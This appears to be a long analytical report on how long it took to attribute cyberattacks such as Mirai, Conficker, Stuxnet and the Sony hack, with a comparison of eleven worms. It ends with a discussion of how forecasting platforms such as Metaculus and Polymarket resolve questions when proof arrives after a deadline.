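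So the court documents supported the researchers' explanation of the motive but not the story about Assange. The plea doesn't cover writing the original Mirai, and it establishes the guilt of one participant without naming the "others". The Department withheld that participant's name, as the law on juvenile cases requires, and the hearing was closed to the public. The person admitted to acts of juvenile delinquency, which American law treats differently from an adult's criminal conviction.

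For Mirai's makers, the lag was 4.6 months to the first public identification and a little over 15 months to a legal finding. For the Dyn attack, the lag to a legal finding was almost 50 months, measured from the day of the attack because it was public at once. A question on whether anyone would plead guilty to the Dyn attack could have resolved yes in December 2020, but the plea would not have been enough for a question that required the attacker's name.

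## Was the Conficker mystery ever solved?

The mystery was probably solved in 2015, when three researchers who had studied Conficker from its early weeks traced it to a group of Ukrainian criminals. Most experts now seem to accept their explanation, though many accounts still describe the worm's creators as unknown. Few people could read the researchers' paper, and the wider public learned of it only when the journalist Mark Bowden described it in the *New York Times* in June 2019, more than ten years after the worm appeared. No court has confirmed the explanation, and no conviction for writing the worm has come to light, although some accounts give the impression that a Swedish businessman went to prison for it.

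Conficker spread mainly through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed on 23 October 2008. Many owners never installed the fix. A year later the worm was still on between five and thirteen million computers, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security of the companies, researchers and internet registries that joined forces against the worm.

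The clock starts on 21 November 2008, when researchers detected the first version. Sensors at SRI International, an American research institute, had picked up a surge in infections the evening before, but a day makes no difference to lags as long as these:

| Date | Months since discovery | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | 0 | Researchers detected the first version |
| 12 February 2009 | 2.7 | Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction |
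| 7 April 2009 | 4.5 | The last known version began installing spam software and fake antivirus software |
| Late July 2009 | 8 | Members of the working group said that the worm probably came from Ukraine |
| June 2011 | 31 | Ukraine's security service said that a criminal gang had used Conficker |
| 17 August 2012 | 45 | Mikael Sallnert pleaded guilty to crimes connected with fake antivirus software |
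| December 2015 | about 85 | A restricted journal published the researchers' paper |
| 29 June 2019 | 127 | Bowden described the paper in the *New York Times* |

### Why researchers suspected Ukraine

Conficker gave investigators less to trace than Mirai did. Mirai's users ran command servers whose addresses researchers could look up. A computer infected with Conficker instead used the date to generate a new list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions, so the author needed to register only one. The working group calculated the lists in advance and blocked the addresses. This mostly kept the author from sending orders, but it also gave the author little reason to set up a server that investigators could have traced.

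The way Conficker got into computers didn't help identify who made it either. Stuxnet's use of previously unknown Windows flaws suggested a government, but Conficker used a publicly known flaw, and Chinese hackers had reportedly been selling a $37.80 kit for exploiting it.

The best early clues were in the first version's code. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, described two checks that spared Ukrainian computers. The worm looked up the country of each internet address it was about to attack and skipped any in Ukraine. It also shut itself down if it reached a computer with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. Other researchers had seen the same shutdown in Antivirus XP, a fake antivirus program from Baka Software, a company registered in Kyiv. One of them had suggested that the program's makers were avoiding victims in their own country so that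 the local police would leave them alone.

Porras and his colleagues at SRI may also have detected the worm's author at work. They had registered some of the addresses that the first version used, to count the infected computers that contacted them. On 27 December 2008, two days before anyone detected the second version, they received two requests in the second version's format. The first version could not produce that format, and the second was programmed not to contact any address until 1 January. The researchers concluded that somebody who knew the new format had typed the requests by hand, or that somebody was running a test program that combined the two versions. One request came from a network in Kyiv and the other from Buenos Aires.

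None of this identified a person, and Porras and colleagues described the question of who was responsible as open. A programmer anywhere could have copied the keyboard check from other malware, or added it to put the blame on Ukrainians. The second version dropped that check, and Ukraine was soon among the countries with the most infections. The Kyiv request is harder to dismiss, because whoever sent it knew about software before its release. But attackers often work through other people's computers, and the sender was presumably not in both Kyiv and Buenos Aires, so the addresses are weak evidence of where the sender was.

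In April 2009 infected computers downloaded new software from a server in Ukraine, which again suggested a Ukrainian author but didn't prove it. That summer, members of the working group told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that Conficker probably came from Ukraine. They withheld further technical details to avoid tipping off the authors. By late March the group's mailing list already had at least 300 people on it, and The Rendon Group reports that some members feared the author was one of them. After eight months, the public therefore had a likely country but couldn't tell how much more the researchers knew.

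### The raids of June 2011

In June 2011 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that it had seized cash and at least 74 pieces of computer equipment from a criminal gang, KrebsOnSecurity reported. According to a machine translation of the SBU's press release, the gang had used Conficker to install scareware, which shows false virus warnings to frighten people into paying for a useless fix. It had then used the scareware to install a virus that stole victims' banking details.

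This was part of an international operation called Trident Tribunal. In its press release, the Department of Justice reported the seizure of 22 computers and servers in the United States and 25 abroad, and described a scareware scheme that had taken $72 million from about 960,000 victims. The department thanked the SBU for its help but didn't mention Conficker. It also announced charges against two people arrested in Latvia, but they belonged to a different ring, which had spread scareware through an advertisement on a Minneapolis newspaper's website. A reader of both the Ukrainian and American announcements could easily have mistaken those two for Conficker suspects.

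When Krebs asked the FBI, a spokeswoman said there were indications that a Conficker variant was "one of the delivery mechanisms" for the scareware. This is a much weaker claim than that the gang wrote Conficker. The gang could have rented access to infected computers from whoever wrote the worm, just as Mirai's makers rented out their botnet. Even the SBU, at least in translation, said only that the gang had used Conficker.

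Some evidence supported the connection. The SBU's press release quoted Norman Sanders, an FBI agent in Seattle known in the security industry as the head of the bureau's Conficker investigation. It also said that the two countries had discovered they were investigating the same people. But KrebsOnSecurity found that the SBU's photograph of the seized computers was identical to one the SBU had published the previous autumn, after raids on a different group of hackers. Krebs couldn't tell whether this was carelessness or an attempt to deceive. The SBU said that the FBI had been working on the case for three years, but Conficker had existed for only 31 months. Unless the SBU was rounding up, the investigation began with the scareware, not the worm.

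The American court records were sealed, so outsiders couldn't check the FBI's evidence. Ukrainian police arrested three men in connection with Conficker that year, but there is no public record that anyone prosecuted them. Microsoft's reward was still outstanding at the time of the raids.

### What Mikael Sallnert was convicted of

Some accounts treat Sallnert, a Swede, as the only culprit convicted over Conficker. Police arrested him in Denmark in January 2012, and he was sent to the United States two months later. In December 2012 an American judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and ordered him to give up $650,000.

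According to the Department of Justice's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*, Sallnert set up credit card processing for the ring, knowing that his partners were tricking people with false warnings. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to gaining access to a protected computer to help carry out a fraud. The Department didn't mention Conficker, although the second charge may sound as if it concerned the worm. Sallnert's services processed some $5 million of the ring's payments between about August 2008 and October 2009, so he was working for the ring about three months before Conficker appeared.

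American prosecutors convicted one other member of the ring, Alexander Mihailovski of Belarus, who also processed card payments. He was sentenced to four years in January 2017. The Department of Justice's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017) calls him the second foreign national prosecuted in the scheme and doesn't mention Conficker either. More than eight years after the worm's discovery, the Department had convicted two people who collected money for a gang that may have used Conficker, but nobody for writing or releasing it.

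The two stories are easy to confuse. The SBU said that the scareware gang had used Conficker, and Sallnert, who worked for the gang, went to prison. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) refers to "the Ukrainians and the Swede charged in the case", which readers could easily take to mean a case against Conficker's authors. Other accounts go further and say that police arrested four men believed to be responsible for the worm and that one of them pleaded guilty. Sallnert did plead guilty, but to a different offence. Journalists made the same kind of mistake when they linked the guilty pleas of Mirai's authors to the attack on Dyn. A resolver who relied on such accounts could have recorded a legal finding that was never made.

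### A paper that few people could read

Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran left the question of authorship open in 2009, but in a December 2015 article they traced Conficker to a group of Ukrainian cybercriminals. It appeared in the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, which a group of American government agencies publishes for a small number of experts with security clearances. The article wasn't classified, but hardly anyone outside that readership knew of it until Bowden, who wrote a 2011 book about Conficker, obtained a copy in 2019.

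In the passages that Bekker quotes, Bowden wrote that most experts now believed Conficker was the work of Ukrainian criminals building "a platform for global theft", though he acknowledged that some still disagreed. Bekker adds that, in Bowden's view, the paper makes a strong case against the theories that academics had written the worm as an exercise and that a government had built it as a weapon.

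Bowden's article is the best candidate for the first public identification of Conficker's authors, with a lag of 127 months. The restricted paper doesn't count, because the public couldn't read it. For about three and a half years, or a third of the whole lag, the answer existed and simply wasn't public. (A forecasting question about the authors, even one with a ten-year deadline, would have closed before Bowden's article appeared.)

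By June 2011, the SBU had publicly connected a Ukrainian gang with Conficker. It accused the gang of using the worm rather than writing it, and published little evidence even for that, so its statement was not a reasoned claim about authorship. One could still argue for June 2011 as the attribution date, because if the people the SBU raided did write Conficker, the police had found them after 31 months.

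The 2019 account still deserves only limited confidence. The researchers knew the worm as well as anyone, and their conclusion fits the clues they had published ten years earlier. But most readers have to trust Bowden's description of a paper they can't easily get, much as readers of Sanger's account of Stuxnet had to trust his unnamed officials. A leak investigation and new technical evidence later supported Sanger's account. The closest thing to such support for Conficker is the SBU's 2011 statement, which has its own problems.

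### What was Conficker for?

The public evidence about what Conficker was for is weaker than the evidence about who wrote it. Researchers have proposed several theories of its purpose, and most of them fit the same few facts.

The simplest explanation is that the author wanted to sell scareware. The first version made infected computers try to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a business that paid hackers to spread its fake antivirus software. The hackers who sold the most earned hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, and when Conficker appeared they were near the end of a sales contest with a Lexus as the grand prize. On 24 November 2008 the site received more than 83 million requests in 12 hours, from at least 179,000 internet addresses. A hacker who supplied the software to all those computers could have made a lot of money.

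But Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks examined the site's logs and found that the requests went to a page that didn't exist, so there was nothing to download. He added that if the file had been there, so many downloads would probably have crashed the site. This suggested that the author may have been a competitor who wanted to shut TrafficConverter down, either by flooding it with traffic or by drawing the attention of the police, a theory KrebsOnSecurity also described. It's impossible to tell from the logs which theory is right, because a badly organised sales campaign and a deliberate attack would have produced much the same traffic.

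The strongest evidence for a commercial motive came in April 2009, when the last version of Conficker installed two programs on infected computers: Waledac, which sent spam and could steal data, and Spyware Protect 2009, which was scareware. The computers accepted only files signed with the author's key, so whoever supplied these programs must have had the key or the author's cooperation. The last version was also programmed to delete itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group notes that this made it look as if the author had rented the botnet to another criminal group for a few weeks. However, some analysts thought this use was too ordinary for such an impressive botnet and wondered whether it was a diversion.

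People who suspected a government pointed to the author's skill and speed. The worm's second version used MD6, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file to check whether anyone has altered it. Cryptographers had published MD6 only about two months earlier, and when they corrected a flaw in it, the worm's author soon adopted the correction. This shows that the author followed cryptography closely. The podcast Malicious Life goes too far in presenting it as proof that the author was either a very sophisticated criminal or a state, because anyone could read the MD6 paper, and using a published method is much easier than inventing one. The Rendon Group found little public evidence of a state's involvement.

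A few members of the working group hoped that the author was a student whose experiment had got out of hand. The early use of MD6 doesn't count much against this theory, since a student of cryptography might well have read about it. But the author went on to release four more versions in less than five months, several of them in response to the working group. When the group blocked the 250 daily addresses, the author raised the number to 50,000 and let infected computers pass updates directly to each other. A student horrified by the worm's success would hardly have worked so hard to keep control of it, or let it install scareware.

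Bowden argues that Conficker's creators wanted to steal, but that the worm spread so well and drew so much attention around the world that it became "too hot to use". This would explain why they built such a large botnet, used it briefly for a small scareware campaign, and then released no further versions.

The timing is a problem, though. By mid-February 2009 the worm had infected the British, French and German armed forces, Microsoft had offered its reward, and a coalition of companies was publicly working against it. Its creators carried on for almost two more months and released their most elaborate version in that time. They may have lost their nerve only in April, after weeks of press coverage, including a report on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Or the working group may have made the botnet too hard to use, at least on the millions of computers still infected with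 the early versions. Both explanations could be true, and neither depends on the creators being Ukrainian.

Investigators have so little evidence because Conficker was a tool for installing other software. Stuxnet's code contained the speeds of the motors it was meant to damage, and researchers could record the targets that Mirai's users chose. Conficker would run any file its author signed, whether that file stole passwords, sent spam or attacked a power grid. A thief, a spy agency or a curious student could have written the same worm, and only the files they sent afterwards would have revealed the difference. Conficker's author sent almost no files except during the few weeks in April and May 2009.

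The working group probably prevented some of the evidence from ever existing when it blocked the addresses, but the owners of the infected computers were better off for it. Testimony or private messages from the worm's authors could still settle the question. The plea agreements supplied that kind of evidence for Mirai, but nobody has had to make such an admission about Conficker.

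## Why did the delays differ, and how typical are they?

Mirai's makers were fairly quick to find because they were careless and lived within reach of the FBI. The governments behind Stuxnet could refuse to talk, and Conficker's author left few traces. None of these delays is extreme. The last part of this section lists eleven well-known worms and wipers (malware that destroys data), including these three. Four of the eleven had a publicly known culprit within two weeks, and four remain unsolved after more than twenty years.

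The table gives the months from public discovery to each level of attribution. The attack on Dyn has its own row, counted from the day it happened, because people other than Mirai's creators carried it out.

| Case | Intent | First public identification | Official attribution | Legal finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 23.5 (target clear by 4.9) | 7.0, for the sponsors | None so far from the United States or Israel; Iran accused both after 10 | None so far |
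| Mirai's makers | 15.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| The attack on Dyn | About 50 (researchers had a good explanation within a year) | None so far by name | About 50, without a name | About 50, for one unnamed participant |
| Conficker | None so far | 127, with limited confidence | None so far for writing the worm; Ukraine accused a gang of using it after 31 | None so far |

These entries don't all deserve the same trust. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) ranks a court's finding of guilt first, followed by indictments, statements by American officials, research by security companies, news reports that cite unnamed officials, and finally claims by victims. Mirai has the best kind of attribution, while the case against Stuxnet's sponsors rests mostly on one of the weaker kinds. A low rank means that outsiders can't easily check a claim, but the claim may still be true.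 Iran's accusation, for example, would count as conjecture because Iran was the victim, yet it seems to have been right.

### What speeds an investigation up or slows it down

Mirai's main author used one email address under two nicknames and registered a web address through a little-known company. State hackers make similar mistakes. According to *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, FBI director James Comey said in January 2015 that the North Koreans who attacked Sony Pictures had failed to hide their real internet addresses. Attackers can also give themselves away by reusing their tools. Security companies soon found technical links between NotPetya, a wiper that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, and a group associated with earlier attacks on the Ukrainian power grid. Conficker's author released five versions of one worm and then stopped, which left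 investigators little to compare it with.

Attribution also depends on someone wanting to identify the culprit. Krebs spent months on Mirai after it had knocked his own website offline. Microsoft tried to motivate informants with money, which works only if someone knows the answer and is willing to sell it. In May 2004, acquaintances of Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old German student, asked the company whether it would pay for the name of the person behind Sasser, a worm that was crashing Windows computers around the world. Police arrested Jaschan about a week after the worm appeared. Microsoft's later reward for Conficker's author was still unpaid after two years.

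All three cases are unusual in that they attracted far more attention than an ordinary attack. Most organisations never get an attribution investigation, according to *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*. Rich victims can pay for one, and security companies investigate attacks on prominent political targets to show off their skills.

Jha, White and Norman, who made Mirai, all lived in the United States, so the FBI could question them and prosecutors could negotiate guilty pleas. Russian military intelligence officers are much harder to reach because Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. American prosecutors charged six of them in October 2020 over NotPetya and other attacks, but a court is unlikely to rule on the charges. *Games States Play in Cyberspace*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the charges came about three years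 after the crimes on average. Criminals can also stay out of reach. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, listed 39 American hacking indictments since 2014, starting from cases in which the accused were absent. Twenty-five were against criminals and 14 against state-backed hackers.

When suspects live abroad, the police there have to help. Ukrainian police arrested three men over Conficker, but no prosecution is known. Investigators had even less luck at first with the Storm worm, which spread by email from January 2007. A year later, Schneier (2008), in *FBI Knows Identity of Storm Worm Writers*, passed on what he called an "interesting allegation" that American officials already knew who ran Storm but the authorities in St Petersburg wouldn't cooperate.

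In 2017 Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian from St Petersburg, while he was on holiday in Barcelona. The next year he pleaded guilty in the United States to running a botnet, and the Justice Department said he had also run Storm, an earlier one. If the allegation was true and Levashov was one of the people the officials had in mind, they knew his name for about ten years before they could do much with it.

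People who know the answer may also choose not to publish it, or may publish it where few can read it, as happened with Conficker. In 2016 the American government hesitated to publicly blame Russia for the break-in at the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's governing body. The security company CrowdStrike named two Russian espionage groups on 14 June, the day the DNC disclosed the break-in, but the government waited until 7 October, nearly four months later.

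In August, Comey drafted an article blaming Russia, but officials debated it and never published it. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* attributes much of the delay to fears of seeming to interfere in the presidential election. Governments also have a more general reason to hesitate because, as Eichensehr notes, accusing another government puts them under pressure to follow up with sanctions, indictments or a cyber operation of their own.

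Politics may explain the DNC case but not most others. For her Stanford thesis, *Strategic Publicity*, Lee (2021) collected the US government's public accusations against other states from 2010 to 2020 and data on their timing. She found no systematic effect on timing from domestic politics, relations with the accused state, or whether a private company had already named the culprit. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a company's report will soon bring an official statement.

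Lee also found that the government had no single process for accusing another state, and did so through technical alerts, criminal charges, and official and unofficial statements. Her two case studies, of Iranian attacks on American banks and the Russian hacking campaign Dragonfly 2.0, suggest that the timing depended partly on how the agency involved was organised. Political delays are still possible in individual cases, but these differences make them hard to predict.

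Secrecy can delay an attribution or make it hard to check, as with Sanger's unnamed sources on Stuxnet. A government that accuses someone openly must decide how much evidence to release. Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) write in *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* that people may doubt the government has found the real culprit if it publishes too little, but publishing too much may reveal how its spies found out.

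### How experts came to doubt the FBI over Sony

The FBI faced this dilemma after hackers wiped much of Sony Pictures' computer network on 24 November 2014. The hackers demanded that Sony stop showing *The Interview*, a comedy about North Korea, and many people immediately suspected North Korea. On 17 December the journalist Kim Zetter argued in *Wired* that hacktivists were more likely. Two days later the FBI officially blamed North Korea, saying that the malware, infrastructure and tools overlapped with those in earlier North Korean attacks. It gave no specifics.

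Many security researchers were used to seeing the data behind a claim, and several prominent ones rejected the FBI's claim. Two people at small security companies said their own analyses pointed to a different culprit. Other experts, including Krebs, thought the FBI was probably right. Credible specialists were divided that Christmas, so asking them would not have settled the question.

Comey answered the critics on 7 January 2015 by revealing the mistake with the internet addresses, but he persuaded few of them. One critic, Jeffrey Carr, then published a claim that Russian hackers were still inside Sony's network. Even if that was true, it didn't clear North Korea, because two groups can break into the same network, as they did at the DNC. The claim also came from a Russian hacker who said he had worked for the Russian state.

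In 2018 American prosecutors published a long criminal complaint against a North Korean, Park Jin Hyok, that gave much more of the evidence. It strengthened the FBI's original accusation, so the doubters were the ones who needed correcting, though they had been right that the public couldn't check what the FBI said in 2014. Official attribution took 25 days and a detailed public case took almost four years, but there is still no legal finding.

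*Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* goes further, arguing that releasing some of the evidence weakened the government's case because it gave critics particular facts to explain away. That may be true of the debate in early 2015, but it seems a poor reason to publish less, given how much the detailed complaint later added.

### Why most recorded attributions look quick

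Three famous cases and a few comparisons can't show how long attribution usually takes, but the cyber incident database EuRepoC has far more data. According to its tracker, most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, though some take 50 months or more. By comparison, Mirai's 4.6 months would look a little slow and Conficker's 127 months would look highly unusual.

But the tracker makes attribution look faster than it is, because it counts attributions and not incidents. In the attribution file of EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which covers 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024, one incident can fill several rows. Suppose there are three attacks:

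- A gang boasts of the first attack on the same day. Two security companies name the gang within a month, and a government does so after 30 months.
- A company names the culprit in the second attack after 40 months.
- Nobody ever names the culprit in the third.

Three of the five attributions came within four months, but all three were for the first attack, and the other two attacks still had no known culprit at that point. One of the three was only the gang's own claim of responsibility, though EuRepoC does count such claims. The third attack was never attributed, so it isn't included in the three-of-five figure.

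However, EuRepoC's lags include the time before anyone noticed the attack. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* (2023) puts the average delay before an incident reaches the media at six months, and the longest at 53 months. Some of the slow attributions may therefore have come soon after the public learned of the attack. It's hard to say how much this offsets the other problems without recalculating the lags from public discovery.

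Other lists leave out even more unsolved cases. The Congressional Research Service lists only attacks that the US government has attributed, so its list can't show how often attribution fails. The Internet Governance Project examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 and found that 70 (85%) had been publicly attributed, mostly by private organisations without any government involvement. However, those incidents came from a list of state-sponsored operations, and an attack usually gets onto such a list because somebody already has an idea of who was behind it. The share for all attacks is therefore probably lower.

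EuRepoC also reports that attribution is getting quicker. That may be true, but recent data would give this impression even if nothing had changed. At the end of 2026, every attributed attack from 2025 will have a lag of less than two years, because slower attributions won't have happened yet. Data on stolen records have the same problem. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) gives a median delay of 49 days between breach and submission for breaches submitted to one database in late 2012, but a tenth took more than 570 days. Anyone who looked at similar breaches after five months would have missed about the slowest quarter.

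Axios' *The hacker blame game isn't working anymore* (2024) gives examples of faster attribution. The US government took about four months to blame China for the 2021 hack of Microsoft Exchange email servers, but only a little over a week in August 2024 to blame Iran for hacking Donald Trump's campaign. Axios credits better tools and closer work with companies. However, the FBI took only 25 days to attribute the 2014 Sony hack, so a few prominent cases don't establish a trend.

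### Eleven worms and wipers

The short list below gives a better idea of how often attribution fails because it includes unsolved cases. It contains well-known worms and wipers discovered between 1988 and 2017. To qualify, a program had to spread without anyone opening an email and infect at least 50,000 machines or, in 1988, about a tenth of the internet. Programs qualified whether or not anyone found the culprit. Each lag ends at the first public identification or, for unsolved cases, in October 2026.

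| Malware | Public discovery | Responsible party | Months to first public identification | Months to legal finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | Robert Tappan Morris, an American student | 0.1 | 14.7 |
| Code Red | 13 July 2001 | Unknown | More than 302 | None so far |
| Nimda | 18 September 2001 | Unknown | More than 300 | None so far |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | Unknown | More than 284 | None so far |
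| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | Unknown | More than 277 | None so far |
| Sasser | 30 April 2004 | Sven Jaschan | 0.3 | 14.3 |
| Conficker | 21 November 2008 | Probably Ukrainian criminals | 127 | None so far |
| Stuxnet | 17 June 2010 | The United States and Israel | 7.0 | None so far |
| Mirai | 31 August 2016 | Paras Jha and partners | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | North Korean hackers | 0.3 | None so far |
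| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Russian military intelligence | 0.1 | None so far |

Some of the quick identifications were less precise than others. The *New York Times* named Morris personally after three days. WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. Symantec named only a hacking group, Lazarus, after ten days, and the United States formally blamed North Korea seven months after the attack. Ukraine's security service accused Russia's special services of NotPetya after four days, but the United States, Britain and their closest intelligence allies didn't accuse Russia until February 2018.

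Blaster belongs among the unsolved cases because nobody has publicly identified its original author. An American teenager, Jeffrey Lee Parson, did plead guilty in 2004, but to releasing a modified copy.

Slammer infected most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes, but after 284 months it still hasn't been attributed, and it may never be. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that only a minimum is known for the lag.

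The median lag across all eleven cases is 7.0 months. This is the lag for Stuxnet, which comes sixth when the cases are ordered from shortest to longest, with the four unsolved ones last. Leaving out the unsolved cases cuts the median to 0.3 months, or about ten days. The full list has a median only because fewer than half the cases are unsolved. Its average can't be calculated, because nobody knows the final lag for unsolved cases such as Slammer.

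Even the 7.0-month median depends heavily on which worms are included. Code Red II and Welchia, two less famous worms from 2001 and 2003, would also qualify, and nobody has publicly identified their authors either. Adding them would make Conficker the middle case and raise the median to 127 months. Including email worms would add both solved and unsolved cases. Police arrested Melissa's author within a week in 1999, while MyDoom's author, from 2004, remains unknown.

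The share of cases attributed by a given time is more informative than the median delay. Four of the eleven cases were attributed within two weeks, and six within seven months. The other five were still unattributed after a year, and only Conficker has been attributed since. Its delay was extreme among the attributed cases, but not unusual among those still open after a year.

The delays before legal findings varied less. A jury convicted Morris after 14.7 months, a German court convicted Jaschan after 14.3, and the guilty pleas of Mirai's makers became public after 15.4. All of them were young men living in countries willing to prosecute them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a legal finding normally takes a year or more, even when the police find the right person quickly. Mirai's makers look typical of this group. The other eight cases have no legal finding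 against the people responsible.

Stuxnet's delay is harder to compare with others because there are few public cases like it. Derian-Toth and colleagues found that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea accounted for 75% of the state-sponsored operations in their data. Security companies that investigate hackers are mostly based in the West, and they rarely expose Western operations. If officials had not talked to reporters, Stuxnet's sponsors might still be only suspects.

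All four unsolved worms on the list date from 2001 to 2003, which is some evidence that attribution has improved. Governments also make far more accusations than they did when Conficker and Stuxnet appeared. The US Justice Department first publicly charged another state's hackers in 2014, according to Rupp and Paulus (2023). Their paper, *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compares 164 official accusations by four countries, 109 of them American. Governments might therefore attribute a worm like Conficker sooner today. But investigators identified the attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya partly by recognising code and methods from earlier attacks, so neither case tells us much about how quickly they could identify a new attacker.

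## What happens to a forecast when the answer comes after the deadline?

When a deadline passes and nobody has shown who caused an incident, a forecasting platform can resolve the question No, annul it, or leave it open until the evidence arrives. The choice can more than halve the chance of a Yes. In the example below, an event has a 20% chance of happening within three years, but the question has only an 8.1% chance of resolving Yes if the proof must also arrive in that time.

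Forecasters can allow for a late answer if they know in advance which rule applies. But platforms leave much of that decision to whoever writes or resolves each question, and in June 2026 traders lost large sums over proof that came one day late.

### The rules on four platforms

On Metaculus, people forecast for points and sometimes prizes, and the staff resolve each question by its written criteria. When they can't, they may close it as "Ambiguous", meaning the facts are too uncertain, or as "Annulled", meaning the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Forecasters get no score either way, so both count as annulment in the sense used here. If nobody knows what caused an incident and the criteria don't cover that possibility, Ambiguous is the natural choice.

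Many questions with an attribution condition would resolve No instead. Metaculus acknowledges that a high burden of proof "tips the scales toward a binary question resolving No", and accepts this in some cases as long as there is a clear way to reach either answer. For example, the question "Will any government publicly blame an AI system for a cyberattack before 2028?" would resolve No if no government had done so by then, regardless of what caused the attacks of the previous two years.

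The deadline is firm only if the question writer includes it in the criteria. Each question has a separate resolution date, which is "often just a guess, and is not binding in any way", according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Some questions must still resolve on that date, using the best information available.

Late proof can still count when a question asks for the date of an event. Metaculus can wait for conclusive evidence before awarding points and still use the date of the event as the answer. If proof published in 2029 showed that an AI system first caused a blackout in 2027, the question could still resolve to 2027. A yes-or-no question that required the proof by 2028 would already have resolved No.

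Late evidence won't necessarily change a resolution. Metaculus sometimes corrects resolutions that were wrong "given the information available at the time", but a No recorded in good faith before anyone had identified the culprit wasn't wrong in that sense. A question writer can use the resolution criteria to ask for a later review, as some do for election results. In competitions, Metaculus has final discretion.

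The Metaculus guidelines also rule out most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Just reading Krebs's case against Mirai's authors critically would take longer than that. For its most important questions, Metaculus can instead appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to decide the answer.

The guidelines recommend that authors apply a test devised by the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say for certain whether the question's criteria were met? One example that doesn't clearly pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it's unclear how to define an AI's goal or tell one goal from another. But a question such as who wrote Conficker, which a clairvoyant could have answered in 2008, can pass the test and still go unanswered for years.

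On Polymarket, traders buy tokens that pay $1 if the outcome they picked is right and nothing otherwise. Each market's rules name a source and an end date, and explain how to handle unclear cases. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a bond, typically $750, which they lose if they are wrong or too early. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. If traders challenge two proposals in a row, the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome.

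A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve, which is enough time to argue over existing evidence but not to wait for an investigation. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, voters can choose Yes, No, "Unknown / 50-50" or "Too Early". "Too Early" makes sense while an answer could still count, but doesn't help once a deadline for the proof has passed.

Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, has also resolved a contract by its exact wording. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a contract on student debt relief that counted only relief made through a law or an executive order. The relief came in another way, so traders who had correctly predicted it lost their money.

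Manifold makes it easiest to wait for a late answer. Its users trade with play money called mana, and the person who creates a market usually resolves it. If a market's closing date has passed and the outcome is still ambiguous, Manifold's guidance is that moderators should reopen the market where appropriate. However, Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* excludes from the site's rankings any market that can never resolve or could only resolve one way.

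The creator of a Manifold market can also settle it at a percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this over annulment when something partly happened, so an event might count as 75% Yes. This works less well when the cause is unknown, because an AI system either chose the target or it didn't, and a 75% settlement would pay traders according to the creator's guess.

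### The bitcoin sale that came to light a day late

In May 2026 Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June.

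The market's original rules called for a Yes resolution "if MicroStrategy sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the final day, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. (MicroStrategy is the company's older name.) After the disclosure, the price of a Yes share rose to 81 cents. Polymarket then added a note to the rules: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." In the final vote, 98.6% of the voting power went to No.

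One trader said he lost $500,000 because he reread the rules on 1 June, saw that they were about the sale, and bought Yes while the market was still open. His opponents answered that nobody could have confirmed the sale from public information before the deadline. The Block also quotes analysts at Galaxy Research, who argued that markets "should price what happens" and that platforms should fix the criteria when they list a market.

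The traders who bought Yes had the better argument. The original wording didn't require anyone to confirm the sale by 31 May, and Polymarket tells users that a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent. One day was not a long wait, though a platform needs some limit on how long it will wait for hidden facts to emerge. The lopsided vote is weak evidence for the other side because the voters already had the new note to apply.

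Nobody disputed who had sold the bitcoin, and the company announced it the next day. If Polymarket had applied the same rule to a market on who attacked Dyn, the guilty plea would have come about four years after the deadline.

### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Russia's president blamed the United States and Britain, while many in the West suspected Russia. German prosecutors eventually focused on a group of divers who had rented a yacht in Rostock.

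In *Will an investigation conducted by or on behalf of any NATO government* (2023), Metaculus asked forecasters whether such an investigation would report before 2025 that the United States had been involved in the sabotage. The community put the chance at 0.4%, and the question resolved No. It was fairly easy to resolve because it depended on the contents of an official report rather than on who was actually involved. The No therefore shows only that no such report appeared in time.

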